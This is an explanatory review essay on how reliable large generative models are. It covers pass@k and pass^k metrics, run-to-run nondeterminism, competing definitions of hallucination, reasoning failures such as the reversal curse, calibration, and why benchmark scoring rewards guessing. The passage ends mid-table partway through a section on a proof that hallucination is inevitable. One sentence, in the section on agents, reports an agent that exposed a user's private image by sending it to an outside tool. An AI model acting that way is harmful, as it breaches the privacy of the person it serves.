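# How Reliable Are Large Generative Models? What Capability Reviews Show and Where They Disagree

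## Large generative models and the reviews that assess them

A large generative model is a large neural network, trained on a broad collection of text, images or recordings, that produces new text, computer code, images, video or audio on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made the text-writing kind familiar to the public. Researchers often call these networks "foundation models", because developers can adapt one to many uses. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The terms overlap but are not interchangeable, since some foundation models sort or label text but generate nothing.

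Reviews of large generative models assess how well the models perform and how far people can depend on them. The findings are hard to interpret without some background, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A claim that a model "can" do a task may also mean that it succeeded once in a hundred tries or in all hundred.

### Kinds of model

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts large generative models into four kinds by input and output. Large language models take in text and return text, including program code. Multimodal language models also accept images, and some accept audio or video, but they still answer in text. For example, such a model can write the HTML for a web page from a screenshot of a sketched website. Image generators create a picture from a written description or edit an existing picture on instruction,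 and video generators do the same for video.

An earlier review from January 2023, *ChatGPT is not all you need* (Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán, 2023), also sorted models by input and output, but it had more categories and covered fewer models. Its nine categories were text to image, text to 3D object, image to text, text to video, text to audio, text to text, text to code, text to scientific text, and a group for other models, including AlphaTensor, a system that discovers faster ways to multiply matrices. The review dated all but two of the models to 2022. Only six organisations had deployed them, which the review attributed to the computing power and specialist staff that training requires. The video category had just two entries, Google's Phenaki and a tool that matches sound effects to existing footage.

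Their audio category includes OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text, and Google's AudioLM, which continues a recording with new sound. When raters heard ten-second samples and had to tell human speech from AudioLM's synthetic continuations, they did no better than guessing.

Garrido-Merchán returned to the subject in April 2026 with a different co-author, in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and López López, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the text under human supervision. The survey uses only three main headings, text, image and video, because language models now write code and video generators often produce sound. Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind, creates dialogue and background noise together with the picture. Instead of six organisations, the survey describes dozens of competing frontier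 models, many of them Chinese and many "open-weight" (anyone may download the trained network). It also describes systems that use tools and act by themselves in digital environments.

Those last systems are agents. In an agent, a program called the scaffold runs a model, which may be an ordinary language model. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes a response, which may contain a command, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold, so an agent's score measures the two together.

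### How a model produces output

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything written so far, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Basic training adjusts the network so that real text gets a high probability under this formula.

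Diffusion, the dominant method for images and video, works on the whole picture at once. During training, developers add random noise to real images in controlled amounts, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, guided by the written description, until an image remains. Some image generators use other methods, however, and diffusion can also produce sound. According to Garrido-Merchán and López López, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 builds pictures token by token with the same network that handles text, while Veo 3 applies diffusion to picture and sound jointly.

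Both methods involve chance. A diffusion model that starts from different noise produces a different picture. With a language model, the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, and servers that process several requests together change that order with the size of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this shifts the last digits of the token scores, which can change which token scores higher when two are nearly tied. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift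 in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at temperature zero gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and less than a tenth of the time with the small open model llama3.1-8b.

In an agent, changing one early token can change everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and led to different solution strategies. Across a combination's ten runs, the overall benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation. A new model that beats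 an old one by two points on a single run may therefore be no better. All three models were open-weight and none scored above about 65%, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models, but the same mechanism applies to agents in general.

### Capability and reliability

Since output varies, the question of what a model can do splits in two. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability, as Yang and colleagues define it, means that a model does the job it is meant to do with accuracy, consistency and robustness, above all when conditions are hard, as they are after a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the material in training and the material in use. The definition thus asks for correct answers, for correct answers every time, and for answers that stay correct when circumstances change. (Researchers at Princeton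 have proposed a finer set of measures.)

Three measures cover the first two of these demands. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves on a single try. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k tries. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the share it solves on every one of k tries.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k for Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k suits code because automatic tests can pick out a program that works. Customer service has no such test, and every customer needs the right outcome. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k for agents that handle returns and flight changes. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on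 a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

A model that succeeds on 90% of independent runs of a task has a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.1⁴) of succeeding at least once in four runs and a 65.6% chance (0.9⁴) of succeeding in all four.

Whole benchmarks need more care, because tasks differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the tries are independent, four of them give the following:

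| Problem | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 52.5% | 0.08% |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three | 0.5% | 2.0% | almost 0% |
| Average (pass@1, pass@4, pass^4) | 35.8% | 51.5% | 21.9% |

Raising the average pass@1 to the fourth power would give 1.6%, far below the true 21.9%, because the one easy problem raises the average. In the extreme case, a model with a pass@1 of 90% solves nine tasks in ten every time and the tenth never, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are also 90%. The gap between these two measures therefore provides information that pass@1 doesn't. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every problem had been equally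 hard for it, the last two would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Some problems were clearly far easier for it than others, and it solved a good many on some attempts but not on others.

In practice researchers estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model succeeds c times in n runs of a task, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The standard estimates, which researchers then average over all tasks, are

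pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With nine successes in ten runs, the second formula gives 126/210, or 60%, for four successes in four runs. Raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the fourth power gives 65.6%. This shortcut overstates pass^k on average because chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel once the rate is raised to a power. Ten successes in ten runs also do not establish that the model always succeeds, even though, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, the error bars shrink to zero in that case.

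Each measure also depends on a condition that readers easily miss. Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues drew a hundred samples per problem from an improved Codex. It solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose the sample, but only 44.5% when the researchers chose by the model's average token probability, not far above the 37.7% for a single sample. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that pass^k predicts future performance only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same. Pass^k measures consistency on the same task, so robustness to changed conditions, the third part of the definition, needs other tests.

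### Kinds of review

Most reviews of generative models are narrative surveys, in which the authors select and organize the literature by their own judgement. A good one gives an overview of a field and draws connections that no single experiment could, but it cannot show that the selected studies are typical. Yang and colleagues' narrative survey covers nine topics, including hallucination and bias. It dates from February 2026, but its literature stops at May 2025, which is a long gap in a field where developers release new models every few months.

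The automated survey of April 2026 is more current and needs more checking. Garrido-Merchán and López López warn of possible factual errors, and there are some. For example, the text credits an insurance study to Eling, Nuber and Reck, while the reference list has Eling, Nuessle and Staubli. It is also awkward that a Claude model wrote about its own family, which the survey describes as one that "prioritises reliability and trustworthiness alongside raw performance". The passage gives no figure from repeated runs to support the claim about reliability.

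A systematic review selects studies by a set procedure rather than by the authors' choice. The reviewers state their question, the databases and search terms, and the rules for including a study, and they assess every included study by the same criteria. Another team could repeat the search and should find much the same papers. The review shows what the research on its question reports and how sound that research is. However, weaknesses in the studies carry over into the review, and it cannot cover models released after the search date.

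When enough studies measure the same thing, reviewers can do a meta-analysis, which combines the results into one estimate, gives more weight to the more precise studies, and calculates how much the results differ beyond what chance would produce. That variation matters for generative models because, if the studies used different models, prompts and tasks, the pooled accuracy may not describe any system that people use. Some authors also use the term loosely. The "meta-analysis" in the Garrido-Merchán and López López survey compares model specifications and ratings from Chatbot Arena instead of pooling studies. Those ratings come from website visitors voting for the output they prefer, so they don't measure how often the answers are correct.

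An umbrella review takes other reviews as its sources. It can cover a whole discipline and reveal whether reviews of the same question agree. However, it adds further delay and risks double counting, since several of the reviews may include the same popular experiment.

Audits of the literature assess the research rather than the models. An auditor might take a few hundred papers and count how many name the exact model version, report the settings or repeat their runs. Bjarnason and colleagues remark that most researchers run an agent only once per task, and an audit could measure how common this is. The results indicate how far the published claims can be trusted, but they don't measure how well the models perform.

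The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert assessment, closer in form to a commission of inquiry than to a journal article. Bengio and colleagues had a writing team of more than 30 people and a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then reviewed a consolidated version, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to adopt. This process can weigh test scores, security incidents and forecasts together, which no formula could do. The result is a considered judgement that has faced objections from many sides, but the disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments involved. The 2026 edition is also narrower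 than the report's title suggests, because it concentrates on risks that arise with the most capable models.

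## What the reviews agree the models do well and badly

### Reliable work and its limits

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists five things that most experts agreed the models could do by late 2025. They can converse fluently in many languages, write and debug code for narrow tasks, create highly realistic images and short video clips, solve graduate-level mathematics and science problems in exam style, and help with research, for example by reviewing literature. Test scores support the list. Leading models passed 90% on MMLU, which has undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and 80% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

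These abilities were limited, though, to such things as narrow tasks, short clips and exam-style problems. A companion list covers what the models could not do at that time, and much of it is the same work without those limits. They could not carry out projects of several days alone, avoid false statements with very high reliability, do useful physical work such as housework through a robot, solve problems that need new insight, or perform as well in languages with little online text as in English.

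Coding has the most precise figures. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can reliably handle some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" seems to mean 80% of the time, which is the success rate the best agents reached on 25-minute tasks. On tasks of just over two hours, they reached 50%. These times are how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent takes. AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says agents can complete some tasks of "multiple hours" but gives no success rate in that passage. The two descriptions can both be true, but the half-hour figure is the better guide for a reader who needs dependable results.

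An agent that succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks would complete five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) if its failures were independent. The measured success rate on tasks about as long as those five combined was higher, at 50%. Agents may notice and repair some of their own mistakes, or a minority of hard tasks may account for most of the failures at every length.

These figures go out of date quickly. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article on an interim update to the report, the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours during 2025. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached seven or eight hours by December 2026, though only for benchmark tasks with a clear goal.

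### Jagged performance

Bengio and colleagues call the models' performance "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. A model that solves Olympiad problems may miscount the objects in a picture. An irrelevant detail in a mathematics problem can lower accuracy significantly, and a pop-up advertisement on a website can keep an agent from completing its task. Some of the unevenness reflects the training data, most of which comes from Western sources. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

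Because models' abilities are jagged, success on a hard problem is weaker evidence of success on an easy one than it usually is with people. An examiner who sees a student solve a hard integral doesn't go on to test addition, but would need to test a model on both. However, "easy" here means easy for humans, who have excellent eyesight and a lifetime of handling objects. The models' profile may look strange partly because human difficulty is a poor scale for them.

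Progress has been uneven too. Bengio and colleagues report especially large gains during 2025 on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. They credit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and compare possible answers before choosing one. Leading systems continued to fail at some seemingly simple tasks that year.

### Three kinds of failure

Of the nine topics that Yang and colleagues cover, three concern wrong answers in ordinary use: hallucination, uncertainty and distribution shift.

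Bengio and colleagues describe a hallucination as an incorrect "fact" that a model outputs with high confidence. In their example, a system's output referred to a reduced-fare policy for bereaved passengers that did not exist. A passenger has little chance of catching an error like this, because an invented policy reads like a real one. Researchers disagree about what causes hallucinations.

Uncertainty is a problem because a model that cannot signal doubt misleads people even when its error rate is modest. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

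P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Bengio and colleagues find that even leading models give confident wrong answers at significant rates on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. If a model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and sixty are right, for example, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. But calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, isn't enough by itself. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which answers to trust.

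Yang and colleagues also distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. "When did the war end?" doesn't name a war, so more knowledge won't settle the answer, and the model should ask which war is meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so the model should look the answer up or abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the question to a person. A single confidence figure doesn't show which response is appropriate.

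Models can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a system that misclassifies images of the same object when the background lighting changes. With large generative models, outsiders often cannot tell whether a test differs from the training data, because many developers disclose little about that data. A failure on a reworded question may then be the first sign that the original wording was in the training data.

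The three failures can also combine. If conditions change and accuracy falls while the model's stated confidence stays high, the user gets more hallucinations without warning.

Agents fail in additional ways because they act on their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. They also warn that when several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others, although they found little evidence of this from deployed systems. Overall, they judge that hallucinations and many other failures became less likely during 2025. Better training and access to tools helped, but no combination of methods made the models reliable enough for critical uses.

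### What counts as a hallucination

The reviews agree that models hallucinate, but they don't all define hallucination the same way. Bengio and colleagues use the word for false statements in general, including outdated information. Yang and colleagues use it only for false statements made with high confidence. In research on summarising and fact-checking, it commonly means any information that the supplied evidence does not contain, whether or not it is true.

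Suppose a model summarises a company's annual report. The table applies each definition to four possible errors.

| Output in the summary | False statement (Bengio and colleagues) | False and confident (Yang and colleagues) | Absent from the supplied evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong founding date, stated flatly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong founding date, with a warning that it may be wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
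| The founder's correct name, which the annual report omits | No | No | Yes |
| A chief executive whom the annual report names but who has since left, stated flatly | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first row counts under all three definitions. A summarising tool could therefore have a low hallucination rate in one study and a high rate in another while behaving the same way in both, and the average of the two rates would have no clear meaning. For most purposes, a hallucination can be defined as output stated as fact that is either false or not supported by the source given to the model. Researchers should still report the two kinds separately, because a lawyer checking citations cares mostly about falsehood, while a doctor who wants a summary of one patient's notes also needs to know that nothing came from elsewhere.

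### Which limitations researchers study

Yang and colleagues chose their topics by judgement. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often researchers write about different limitations of language models. They collected about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. More than 90% came from arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and the rest came mainly from leading conferences on language processing and machine learning.

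They then used a list of 90 keywords to narrow the collection to 64,110 papers. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read each title and abstract and rated from 0 to 5 how far the paper discussed the limitations of language models. The researchers kept the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher. Half of those were rated exactly 3, the score for papers that discuss one or two limitations in moderate detail without making them the main focus, so the collection is much broader than papers about failures.

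To check whether a language model could reliably find papers about the weaknesses of language models, the team compared Llama's ratings with human ratings of 445 papers. They used weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.74 between Llama and the human raters, and 0.75 among the human raters themselves. That is a strong result for this purpose, but the team chose the best of three models with three prompts each on these same papers, which probably inflates its score a little. Also, one master's student rated 195 of the 445 papers alone, after the group had agreed on the guidelines.

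Kostikova and colleagues sorted the papers by topic in two ways. One method grouped similar texts and put each paper under at most one topic. The other used a language model to propose topics and then decide which applied to each paper, so a paper could have several. Taking both sets of results together, the researchers name reasoning as the most studied limitation, followed by generalisation (coping with new domains and unfamiliar inputs), hallucination, bias and security.

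The order of the themes is less certain than the list itself. Reasoning comes first among the conference papers under both methods. Among the arXiv papers, the single-topic method puts social bias first with 16.8%, then security with 15.9% and reasoning with 10.9%, while the multi-topic method puts a broad category called "trustworthiness" first and reasoning second. The two methods also group individual papers quite differently, with an agreement score of about 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. The same large themes appear each time, so researchers probably do worry about all five, but the evidence that they worry about hallucination more than bias is much weaker.

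The ranking measures how much attention researchers give each limitation. Kostikova and colleagues state that it doesn't measure severity, and it also can't show how often models fail. A limitation may attract papers because it is common, dangerous, or convenient to study. Reasoning problems, for example, are easy to test because they often have answers that a computer can mark. A paper that proposes a remedy for a rare fault counts as much as one that documents a frequent fault.

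On arXiv, the number of papers on bias and fairness rose steeply, even though their share of limitation papers fell from a peak of nearly 25% to about 13%. The number rose because limitation papers as a share of all the arXiv papers in the collection grew 28-fold over the period. The share fell because other subjects, such as security and models that handle images, grew faster.

### Reliability complaints in a review of reviews

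In *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026) present an umbrella review for the field that studies how organisations use computing. They searched three databases in April 2025, found 210 distinct records and kept 28, of which eighteen were literature reviews and ten were research agendas, in which experts propose what the field should study next. Health care is the most common subject, covered by fifteen of the papers.

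Under reliability and accuracy, they record five complaints: hallucination (18 of the 28 sources), outdated or limited knowledge (six), a weak grasp of context (six), inconsistent or drifting performance (five), and a lack of evidence and validation (five). Reasoning, the top subject in the Kostikova ranking, has no separate heading, probably because the readers differ. Computer scientists test reasoning directly, while people who study organisations encounter its failures as wrong advice or a misread situation.

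Eighteen of the 28 sources mention hallucination, but that is not overwhelming confirmation that the problem is common. Eight of the eighteen are research agendas, which offer informed opinion. Of the ten reviews, one scored 0 and another 0.2 on Jarzębowicz and colleagues' quality scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They excluded nothing for low quality because the literature was still small, and they print every score so that readers can discount the weak sources themselves. Several of the reviews cover ChatGPT in medicine over the same two or three years, so they may well rest on some of the same experiments.

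Jarzębowicz and colleagues set a sensible standard for validation in the field, which is to apply the system in a real organisation, with real data, and observe the results over the long term. None of the five complaints is clearly backed by evidence that meets this standard, though hallucination comes closest. The main figures on hallucination come from a review of AI documentation systems in health care by Bracken and colleagues, who found invented information in three of nine studies that used ChatGPT. This count doesn't show how many of the notes contained errors, or whether clinicians caught them. The evidence of inconsistent reliability across clinical situations comes from the same review.

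The evidence is thinner for drift in the strict sense, an unexpected decline in a model's performance over time. Of the five sources under that heading, only one of the research agendas describes it. The others describe different problems that also deserve attention, including instability during training, errors on reworded inputs and system crashes.

The lack of validation weakens favourable claims as much as complaints. Bracken and colleagues also report that in six of nine studies AI-written documentation met or exceeded traditional standards. A hospital considering such a system would need to know how it performed over months of ordinary use, with staff too busy to check every line.

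## The view that failures come from how the models are built

A model that solves Olympiad problems can still miscount the objects in a picture. One explanation is that such failures come from how developers build the models, including the design of the network, the training that fits it to text, and the tests they use to judge the result. If so, larger models of the same kind may fail less often, but they will keep failing in the same ways until developers change the design, the training or the tests. The case is strongest where researchers can trace an error to a particular part of the model.

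### A classification of reasoning failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies such errors in two ways, one of which is by the kind of reasoning. Informal reasoning covers everyday judgement, including judgements about other people. Formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, arithmetic and code. Embodied reasoning concerns physical objects and space, whether the model works from text or pictures or controls a robot that moves the objects.

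The other distinction is between kinds of failure. A fundamental failure comes from the model's design or training, so it appears across many tasks. An application-specific limitation appears in one domain where people expect the model to be competent. In a robustness failure, the model seems to perform well but goes wrong after a change that should make no difference. The table gives examples from the survey.

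| Reasoning | Fundamental | Application-specific | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Old information displaces new | Moral judgements that contradict each other | A different answer when the same choice has different wording |
| Formal | Facts learned in one direction only; miscounting | Mathematical word problems | A different answer when the options change order |
| Embodied | Errors about size, weight or gravity | Physics problems | Missed oddities in a picture |

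The categories overlap. Song and colleagues class cognitive biases as fundamental and add that they appear as robustness failures. This is reasonable, since "fundamental" describes a cause and "robustness" a symptom. But researchers mostly observe symptoms, by giving models carefully designed prompts, and infer the cause. Calling a failure fundamental is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence is much better for some failures than for others.

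### Three failures and their proposed causes

**Interference.** *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) measures proactive interference, the psychologists' term for earlier information disrupting the recall of later information. For example, if a hospital log gives a patient's blood pressure as 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, the current value is 125. In the paper's larger version of this task, the model reads updates to several categories in mixed order and must give the last value of each. In a short example, "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" in between. The full test has 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each.

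Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. Medium-sized models started at 100% accuracy and, with one exception, fell to 0% at 400 updates, while the largest models stayed relatively high. Accuracy still fell when Wang and Sun held input length constant, and telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

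The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the tokens in its input against one another. When a category's value is updated, the old values remain in the input beside the same category name, so all of them are plausible matches. Song and colleagues cite research that attributes failures to attention being spread too widely on complex tasks, and other research that attributes them to training on next-token prediction, which is said to favour familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. Wang and Sun suggest that the models lack the human ability to detach an outdated value from its label. In the psychology experiments they cite, people's recall stops getting much worse after a certain amount of interference.

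All the models declined, whoever made them, which suggests a common cause. However, larger models went much longer before declining, so any limit depends on size. The order of the updates also mattered. When they came in strict sequence instead of mixed order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped to almost zero.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't affect a model's answer, but Song and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. For example, a model might choose Lima when Lima is option B, but Quito when the two cities swap places. Part of the cause may be human bias, which enters through the training text and through the raters whose preferences guide later training.

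Another proposed cause, causal masking, would operate even with unbiased data. Most large language models use this design, in which the network can draw only on earlier tokens when it processes a given token. It therefore processes option A without information about B, C and D, but processes D with information about A, B and C. The model can still compare all four options because it answers after reading them, so masking better explains a bias towards certain positions than an inability to choose. A reasoning model can also restate the options before answering, which might weaken the effect. Song and colleagues report that when developers reduce a bias in one context, it often returns in another.

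A model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, if the training text says "Marta Ilves is the designer of the Tern Bridge" and never states the fact the other way round, a model may correctly say who Marta Ilves is but fail to say who designed the Tern Bridge.

The explanation follows from the way models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on this sentence raises

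p(designer of the Tern Bridge | Marta Ilves)

because the description comes after the name. It does little for

p(Marta Ilves | designer of the Tern Bridge)

because the name never comes after the description.

The evidence that a failure comes from how the models are built is strongest for the reversal curse. Song and colleagues cite a study in which the curse did not affect BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in blanks and can use the words on both sides. The explanation predicts this contrast, although BERT also differs from current chatbots in other ways. The survey also cites an argument that scale alone won't remove the curse, because most facts are rare and even a huge collection of text may state many of them in only one direction. A fairly simple remedy could be to add reversed versions of sentences to the training data, which doesn't require a new network design.

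### Why error-free training data still leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that the basic stage of training produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their argument applies to any model that developers fit to a large body of text, whether or not it uses attention or left-to-right prediction.

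They begin with an easier task than writing, which is to look at a statement and classify it as valid or as an error. Half the test statements come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

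generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In their version for questions and answers, a question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the shares of real text and of the model's own output that have a probability above the threshold. It measures a kind of calibration, based on the probability of text instead of stated confidence. Basic training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better just by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold. If δ is negligible and a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19% of its responses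 about birthdays will be wrong.

The factor of two arises because errors fill half of the test and are equally common, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, it generates that error at least twice as often as the test contains it. When the model instead gives some valid statements too low a probability, calibration still requires the statements below the threshold to have about the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid statements can take up only a little of that total, at most 1/|E| each, so most of it goes to errors.

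How often a model misclassifies statements depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns in its examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to have seen each one. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

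A method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed links the facts a model has seen once to its error rate on facts it has never seen. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things that appear only once, the next observation has about a one-in-five chance of being something new. So if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about a fifth of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays the data never gave. A calibrated model states dates about as often as real text does, and for these people it has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

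The exact result for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts and N is the number of training examples. The term with N is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion. The theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the response "I don't know".

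The theorem fits some familiar observations. For example, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because training text mentions most capitals many times. The theorem fits invented book and article titles less well. Publications are usually mentioned in several places, so few titles should appear only once in training text, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

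The argument also applies only to base models, a limit that the paper's title doesn't suggest. These are models that have finished basic training but that developers haven't yet trained further to be helpful and accurate. Later training can break the calibration that the proof depends on, for example by making "I don't know" more common than it is in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so they need another explanation for why finished models still hallucinate.

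### How grading rewards guessing

Their answer is that most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. If each error instead costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is then better than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

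| Cost of an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 25% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | +0.25 | +0.80 |
| 1 point | 50% | −0.50 | +0.60 |
| 3 points | 75% | −2.00 | +0.20 |
| 9 points | 90% | −6.50 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests favour guessing. They propose stating the penalty for an error in each question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain.

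Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

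The result changed when the researchers put the scoring rule in the prompt. All four models then scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty tested. When errors carried no penalty, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The models were also badly overconfident. Even with the rule in the prompt, all four scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

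The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that they are why hallucinations persist, because it didn't involve training models under different rules or examining how developers choose between them. Kalai and colleagues support only part of the view that failures come from how models are built. They blame training and testing, but explicitly reject the idea that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models.

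### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much stronger claim that no design, training method or amount of data can eliminate hallucination. They define truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from the truth on at least one input.

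The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts by listing all models of a certain type, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. The table shows the start of such a list, with made-up answers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
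| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

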